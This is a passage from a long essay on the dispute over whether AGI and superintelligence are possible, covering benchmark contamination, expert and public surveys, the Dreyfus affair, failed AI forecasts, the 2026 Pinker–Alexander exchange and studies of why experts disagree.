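These two faults affect scores in opposite directions. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, some 16 per cent of the set, and many of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were. Contamination, in which a model has already seen the problems or answers, makes it look better. Landgrebe and Smith note that leading models scored only about 23 per cent on private code in SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, compared with more than 70 per cent on the older one. They add that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference.

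Contamination is hard to rule out. In one experiment that Landgrebe and Smith describe, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess what it was. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in all cases. Rankings based on users' votes have a different weakness. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. Even if ten versions were equally good, the highest-scoring one would appear about one and a half standard deviations better than average by luck.

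A model cannot memorise the answers if the problems have really been kept private. The ARC Prize Foundation does not publish its test games, but it calls them "semi-private" because it has to send their contents to companies' servers to test their models. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, though Epoch has kept some back. That is a good reason to want results from other companies' models too. The new theorems of 2026 avoid this difficulty because nobody had the answers.

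Keeping test problems private does not stop developers from training on similar ones. Sutskever suspects that researchers do this without intending to cheat. They want good results on release day, so they take inspiration from the tests when they design exercises for reinforcement learning. A company could train its model on thousands of small games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The model would then become good at unfamiliar small games, which is a real ability but a narrower one than being able to learn anything.

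Landgrebe and Smith expect their prediction to come true on tests that continually renew their material and keep it out of training. ARC-AGI-3 partly fits this description, and the best score on it rose from almost zero to well over half in six months. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a game with fixed rules is not the open world. That reply would be consistent with their theory, but it would also mean that no computer game could count as evidence against it.

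### What researchers expect

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on a survey that addressed the known-method claim almost directly. The AAAI asked 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76 per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. However, some respondents may have taken "current approaches" to mean only pre-training, and all of them answered before the results of 2026.

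The results of older surveys depend heavily on how the questions were worded. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that only 5 of the 89 who answered said "today", while 19 said "never". LLMs were developed without that understanding, so brain science may have been the wrong science to ask about.

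Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, mostly AI researchers and participants in conferences on the theory of AI, to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave even odds that machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" would exist by 2040. The survey also asked which approaches might contribute most, and people could choose several. Cognitive science was chosen by 48 per cent, neural networks by about 40 per cent, and methods "currently completely unknown" by 32.5 per cent. So even before LLMs, many experts thought an undiscovered method might be one of the main contributors, though most did not choose that option.

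The group AI Impacts has put similar questions to much larger samples. Its 2023 survey covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the equivalent date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have firm beliefs about the date.

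In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, whether and when AGI will arrive. Under its demanding definition, an AGI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

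The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A forecast date does not show what the forecaster thinks is missing. Someone who answers 2050 may expect a breakthrough in the 2040s, or may think the necessary ideas already exist but companies will need another quarter of a century to make them work.

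## How critics and AI researchers have answered each other

Forecasts about AI have caused quarrels since the field was young. In 1961 Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who denied that anyone could turn human know-how into rules, wrote a half-page objection to a talk by Herbert Simon. He was annoyed that AI researchers seemed to think they were a few years from solving problems that philosophers had discussed for centuries. Four years later he made the same complaint at length and started a public row.

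### The Dreyfus affair

In 1965 Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, hired Dreyfus for the summer to write about AI, thinking he would be an impartial critic. In *Alchemy and AI*, Dreyfus argued that research on games, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had all stagnated after an early success. He compared the researchers to alchemists, whose real skill at distilling encouraged them to keep trying to turn lead into gold. Armer delayed the report but decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it, and it became a RAND best-seller.

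Dreyfus's comparison of AI with alchemy supports his case less than he intended. In 1980 physicists at Berkeley used a particle accelerator to turn a tiny amount of bismuth into gold. The alchemists had the wrong method, but their goal was physically possible. Dreyfus's evidence of stagnation likewise counted against the methods of 1965, not against the possibility claim.

AI researchers took the report as an insult. Simon resented seeing RAND's name on what he called "garbage". Seymour Papert of MIT dismissed a third of it as gossip and said that Dreyfus had deliberately taken every quotation out of context. Papert's 1968 rebuttal was subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Dreyfus, who also taught at MIT, recalled that colleagues in AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him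 in public.

Dreyfus had also written that no program could yet play decent chess, and had enjoyed telling how a ten-year-old beat one. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost, and a computing newsletter announced that the machine could beat him. He protested that he had never said a computer would not play chess, and his remark had in fact described the programs of 1965. One loss by an amateur did not refute his claims about human skill, but it showed how quickly a remark about present machines can go out of date.

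Later judgements of Dreyfus were more favourable. By the 1980s, researchers in robotics and neural networks had independently reached some of his views. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, wrote that time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments accurate and perceptive. He added that researchers might have acted on them much earlier if Dreyfus had been less aggressive. If so, the hostility on both sides kept the field working for several more years on a method that Dreyfus had correctly called inadequate.

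### Forecasts by optimists and doubters

Dreyfus had good reason to complain about predictions. The table compares some well-known ones with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a program will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a program will prove an important new theorem within ten years | The program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, in 1996 |
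| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | Not yet |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: researchers will largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation | Not within a generation |
| David Levy, a chess master, 1968: no program will beat him in a match within ten years | He won his bet in 1978, but lost to a program in 1989 |
| Piet Hut, an astrophysicist, 1997: it may take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
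| Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, 2014: perhaps ten years for Go | Two years |

Simon's forecast for chess was about thirty years too early, and Hut's forecast for Go was about eighty years too late. Coulom's case shows that experience building such programs did not guarantee a good forecast. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he later said it had misquoted him.

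In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were much like those whose dates had not yet passed. This suggests that people were choosing a comfortable number of years away rather than calculating a date.

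Predictions based on calculation have also failed. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams worked out a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production doubled. He extended it to human thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. He wrongly assumed that a trend in one quantity would continue and that everything else would follow it.

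Pinker points out that "AI 2027", published in April 2025, named 2027 as the most likely year, though the median estimates behind it were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be unlikely. If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less, they think the event will probably not happen in 2027.

### What critics said about language models

Turing noted in 1950 that people often said a machine would never be kind, fall in love, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for narrow purposes. Critics of language models have often generalised in a similar way, treating a current model's mistake as a sign of what all such models would lack.

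Gary Marcus tested early models by asking how many trophies are on a table if someone puts two there and then adds another. According to Alexander, GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably count the trophies. In a 2022 debate, Alexander predicted that larger models would avoid such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 had no difficulty with such sums. Scott Aaronson, who took part in the discussion, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker, Marcus, Douglas Hofstadter and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were generally more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

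For 25 years, Pinker had opened his psychology course with examples of common-sense reasoning that the best AI could not do. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Will ChatGPT replace human writers?* (2023), he said he had been "terrified" that ChatGPT would make this part of the lecture obsolete. He asked it whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon, and it replied that this had not been specified. Pinker attributed the answer to the model never having processed a text that spelled out that people live for one continuous stretch and then stay dead.

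The explanation has held up less well than the observation. If a model could learn only what some text stated explicitly, later models trained mainly on text should still fail at questions like this, but they now answer them easily. They seem to have learned many facts that writers take for granted.

Alexander says Pinker has found further improvement implausible at every stage since GPT-2 came out in 2019. Alexander cites the same 2023 interview, in which Pinker said of LLMs, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Pinker's sentence continues "but it will improve", however, and he expected ChatGPT to become more impressive once it stopped making things up. He also said machines would "probably always" exceed people at some challenges and not others, which was still true in late 2026. His record is therefore mixed, although he clearly expected far less progress than there has been.

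According to the Chinese news site IT之家, which relayed a report in The Decoder, Pinker admitted in his September 2026 letter that he had underestimated how capable LLMs would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He finds it ironic that many of the people driving the AI race came from the community that had warned about its dangers.

### What a failed forecast shows about an argument

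If an argument implies a forecast and the forecast fails, at least one of the argument's premises is false. Deep Blue's victory over the world champion refuted Hofstadter's view of chess in this way, because Deep Blue lacked general intelligence. But most forecasts in this dispute were guesses that the forecaster's main argument did not imply. Simon's belief that a machine could think is compatible with any date for when one would. Pinker's view that intelligence is a collection of separate mechanisms does not imply that GPT-4 would be unable to count trophies, since engineers might have happened to supply the right mechanism.

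A poor record is a reason to trust the same person's next guess less, especially when the mistakes all lean the same way. But it is easy to score a record unfairly. Someone who had said at the start of every year from 1958 that no program would beat the world chess champion that year would have been right 39 times and wrong once, but that record would not have helped anyone who wanted to know whether computers could ever do it.

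The wording of a forecast also affects whether and when it can be proved wrong. A prediction that something will happen "by 1985" is wrong if it hasn't happened by the end of that year. A prediction that it will "never" happen is wrong as soon as it does, though it can't be proved right. No one can disprove a prediction that it will happen "one day", even though it may come true. Lists of famous mistakes are therefore full of optimists' dated promises and critics' absolute limits, while vaguer predictions from both sides are left out.

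Late in life Dreyfus wrote about what he called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an initial success is the first step on a continuous path to the goal. His brother Stuart had compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. Alexander makes a similar assumption when he expects GPT-9 to improve on GPT-6 as GPT-6 improved on GPT-3. But his argument rests on a long series of steps, most of which happened after he made it in 2022. Critics who expected each model's failures to persist were also extrapolating, and since 2019 their predictions have usually been less accurate. The trend could still stop, because a method can produce steady improvements and still reach its limit before the goal.

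### The conduct of the Pinker–Alexander quarrel

In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X, writing that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position in public. He also accused Pinker of making or spreading the claims that Alexander and others fear AI only because they are male, and that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy.

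Pinker replied that he had never publicly criticised Alexander or called him names, and he apologised for any accidental offence. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most doom scenarios, but not for the people who believe them. He had taken part in only one formal debate with an audience vote, and although his side won, he did not think it had enlightened anyone. Since Alexander likes bets, Pinker asked whether it would be better to bet on predictions that people can check than on who persuades an audience.

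Alexander agreed that live debates are a bad way to seek the truth, but said he had wanted one so he could read Pinker's statements aloud to him and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker used these words as the heading of the first part of his long answer in November. By then, Shapira had discussed whether Pinker owed his opponents a debate in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, on his show *Doom Debates*. Shermer (2026) had also given Pinker a podcast episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, to make his case.

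The written exchange was rude in places, but it probably achieved more than a debate would have. Each man made arguments the other could answer, Pinker conceded a mistake, and readers can look up the interview that Alexander cut short. Papert had earlier answered Dreyfus's report with a chess match, which settled less than this exchange did.

### Whether talk of superintelligence is marketing

In the autumn of 2026, many critics responded to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They attacked the motives of people who give such warnings as well as the claims themselves. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times, in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that for some people such talk may be partly a marketing strategy. The TechCentral.ie column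 *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argued that stories of doom inflate AI companies' claims about their products. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had already argued in *The AI Con* (2025) that "artificial intelligence" is itself a marketing term.

Philip Ball argued more broadly in Prospect that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that this has let it set the terms of debate. In his view, people who promise paradise and people who predict doom are more alike than they seem, because both advertise the technology's power. He quoted Bender's complaint that journalists treat anyone in the industry as an expert and put critics in a "sceptics box".

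When chief executives asked for AI development to slow down, *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (The Irish Times, 2026) listed the motives that cynics suspected. The companies might want a rest from a ruinously expensive race, a cartel, protection from outside regulation, or recognition as vital to national security. The article accepted these suspicions as natural but said everyone should still support the executives, because a request can be sensible whatever the reason for making it.

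How much a motive matters depends on whether a listener is relying on the speaker's word. Let *C* be a claim, such as that superintelligence is near, and let *s* be the event that somebody says so. Bayes's theorem gives

$$\frac{P(C\mid s)}{P(\neg C\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid C)}{P(s\mid \neg C)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}$$

The last fraction is the odds the listener gave the claim beforehand. The fraction before it is the probability that the person would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Suppose an executive would make the claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false, because it attracts investors. A listener who began at even odds should move only to 60 per cent. If the executive had no such motive and would make the claim only 10 per cent of the time if it were false, the listener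 should move to 90 per cent.

A financial motive makes an announcement weaker evidence for a claim, but it does not make the claim less likely than it was before the announcement. Nor does it affect evidence that people can examine for themselves. For example, whether a proof-checking program accepts a proof does not depend on what Anthropic hopes to gain from it.

The marketing charge also fits some statements better than others. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) mentions reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share offering warned of "existential risks to humanity". That would be odd marketing, although companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Coxon left his job, which is hard to explain as marketing. People who play down the danger also have interests. Singal, in *Will AI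 Kill You?*, points out that Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, has more reason than anyone to want the public calm.

Marcus distinguishes what Coxon knows from what he guesses. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but objects to the attacks on Coxon's character, including false stories about how long he had worked at Anthropic. After about three years at the two companies, Coxon can testify to what people there believe, but he has no special authority on whether they are right.

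In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who proclaimed that AGI was close, hoping to slow it down, instead gave LLM companies free publicity and made governments covet the technology. The warnings may have had these effects even if they were entirely sincere, but those effects have no bearing on whether the warnings were correct.

### Religion, science fiction and odd people

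Some critics regard belief in superintelligence as a religion. Fisher and Severini report that many of Ray Kurzweil's critics have made this charge against him, and they can point to his own statements. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet". He also calls the singularity humanity's "destiny" and expects intelligence to spread from Earth and saturate the universe.

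The charge is a fair criticism of Kurzweil's claim that history has a purpose, since he has no evidence for it that a sceptic would need to accept. It does not apply to arguments that don't assume such a purpose. Chalmers's argument from emulation, for example, does not rely on destiny, and he states what would defeat it. The hope or dread that some people feel about a conclusion has little bearing on whether it follows from the premises.

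An essay in the online magazine Persuasion dismisses runaway superintelligence as a stock theme of science fiction. Novelists wrote about trips to the Moon long before anyone went, so an idea's appearance in fiction is weak evidence either way, though films may well explain why this one comes to mind so easily. The essay's better objections, including that every process of improvement eventually levels off, don't depend on the link to fiction.

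Singal calls another shortcut the "Weirdo Argument", which dismisses worries about AI because the people who hold them seem odd. Many of these people come from the rationalist movement, whose members try to reason without bias, or from effective altruism, which applies similar methods to charity. Singal admits that polyamory and other unusual habits are common in these circles, but says they are no reason to discount the claims about AI. He warns readers that he may be biased because he has donated to effective altruism, though his point is sound whoever makes it.

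Pinker has made a more relevant criticism of the same people. In a passage from 2023 that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces, he says that they start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious assumption after another. This is about their reasoning, and if it is true it does make their conclusions less likely. If an argument needs ten independent premises and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is

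$$0.8^{10}\approx 0.11$$

The calculation can mislead when several routes lead to the same conclusion, because only one of them has to hold. It also applies equally to reassuring arguments, since the expectation that superintelligence will never arrive, or will arrive harmlessly, depends on a chain of premises too.

### Doubt as a political tool

People who take superintelligence seriously have raised suspicions of their own. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute warned that companies might promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation or protect their profits. He drew a comparison with the tobacco industry. One tobacco company stated in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product", and the industry paid for research and publicity for decades to make the link between smoking and cancer look uncertain.

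Baum was describing what might happen if superintelligence became a political issue. He distinguished doubt expressed for political ends from honest intellectual doubt, and he did not accuse the critics of his day of the first kind. In 2026 AI companies have not simply followed the tobacco industry's strategy of spreading doubt. Several of their heads announced that superintelligence was close and asked for a slower pace, although Huang called the talk of a singularity made up.

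In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared people who doubt that AI is dangerous with people who reject other scientific findings, looked for the causes of their doubt, and suggested ways to reduce it. One cause he considered was that AI researchers have careers and money at stake.

Calling the critics deniers assumes that they are wrong, which still has to be shown. The label is reasonable when a finding is well established, as the link between smoking and cancer was by the 1960s, after large studies had followed smokers and non-smokers for years. Nobody can run such a study on a machine that does not yet exist, and AI researchers disagree about both the machine and the danger. It also makes more sense to look for the psychological causes of an opinion after showing that the opinion is mistaken. To answer Landgrebe and Smith, researchers have to find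 the faulty premise in their argument, whatever led them to make it.

### One survey read in two ways

Opponents can disagree even about what a set of answers says. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied:

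| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two groups together and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5 per cent of the fellows considered superintelligence to be beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline said that experts did not think it was a threat to humanity.

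Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in the same magazine that the survey had not asked about threats. They argued that a danger more than 25 years away may still be serious, and that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was imminent. Grouped the other way, the answers showed that three-quarters of the fellows thought people would achieve superintelligence one day.

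Both sums are correct. Etzioni's grouping counts against the view that superintelligence is coming soon, and the other grouping counts against the view that it is impossible. Both sides could cite the largest group because its answer supports both points. The 20 people who said "never" matter most to the question of whether superintelligence is possible. They were a substantial minority of distinguished researchers, but the survey did not ask for their reasons. Some may have meant only that people would never manage to build it or would choose not to.

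### Studies of the disagreement

Fisher and Severini studied the dispute through its history and its texts. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and describe "skeptics" as a more varied group who share only a disbelief in such high expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak version. A strong transformationalist says the change is inevitable, as Vernor Vinge did in 1983 when he wrote that the singularity was more certain than the technical means of reaching it. A weak one, such as Bostrom, says it is likely.

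Fisher and Severini argue that the camps disagree less about computers than about how technology develops over long periods. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but he holds that a new technology always takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. Someone can doubt this without disputing any facts about today's chips. Fisher and Severini conclude that strong transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, and that historians and philosophers, as well as engineers, have relevant expertise.

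This describes the arguments from Adams to Kurzweil well, but some recent ones less well. Whether LLMs can find original proofs or generalise to games they have never seen is a question about the technology, and test results have changed the answers since the paper appeared in January 2025. Because the study is not a survey, it also cannot show how many people hold each view or which disagreement matters most to them.

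Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, tried to measure this. They took transcripts of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which many AI researchers and critics have appeared, and used several LLMs to break each guest's opinions into a conclusion and its supporting premises. Every premise went into one of five classes:

- facts about the present
- forecasts
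- causal claims about what leads to what
- definitions
- values

The models also filled in premises that a speaker needed but had not stated. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76 per cent depended on at least one unstated premise.

The researchers then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions by different speakers and looked for incompatible premises. On whether AI threatens human existence, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of 9,182 pairs, compared with 37 per cent of pairs on AI's effect on jobs. The two sides on existential risk disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts or about values. Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree on what present systems can do and that extinction would be unacceptable, but differ on how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could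 recover from a failure.

The study is also relevant to Pinker's complaint about long chains of assumptions. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones had 5.47. If every premise were necessary and had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the average pessimistic argument would hold 54 per cent of the time and the average optimistic one 56 per cent. The extra length made pessimistic arguments on this podcast hardly more fragile, though people may leave out their most doubtful steps.

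These findings are about risk, so they apply only indirectly to whether superintelligence is possible. Fridman's guests are not a random sample of either side. The LLMs also had to guess the 40 per cent of definitions that went unstated. This is a particular weakness here because people in this dispute use "superintelligence" and "AGI" in different senses, so two guests who seem to make opposite forecasts may be forecasting different things.

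In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 per cent, and the other group's was 0.12 per cent. Yet both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important fields by then. The two groups disagreed about how dangerous such machines would be, but largely agreed that they are possible.

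Group loyalty may harden these differences. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models drew over 30,000 signatures, and angry criticism from people who work on AI policy. It identifies an emerging conflict of identity between people most concerned about the harm AI does now and those most concerned about powerful AI in future. A person can consistently worry about both, but may find it awkward to say so after choosing a side.

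### What the public believes

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, more than half of American adults said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. Probably few of them had Deutsch's principle in mind, so the result shows how familiar the idea is more than how good the arguments for it are.

Pollsters have more often asked what people want. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 national survey, 63 per cent of American adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation.

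The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and people tend to answer more cautiously when a question mentions safety. But the Sentience Institute used different wording two years earlier and also found a clear majority for caution. People may support a ban as a precaution even if they think superintelligence is unlikely. Their support still suggests that critics who call superintelligence a fantasy have not persuaded most of the public to ignore it.
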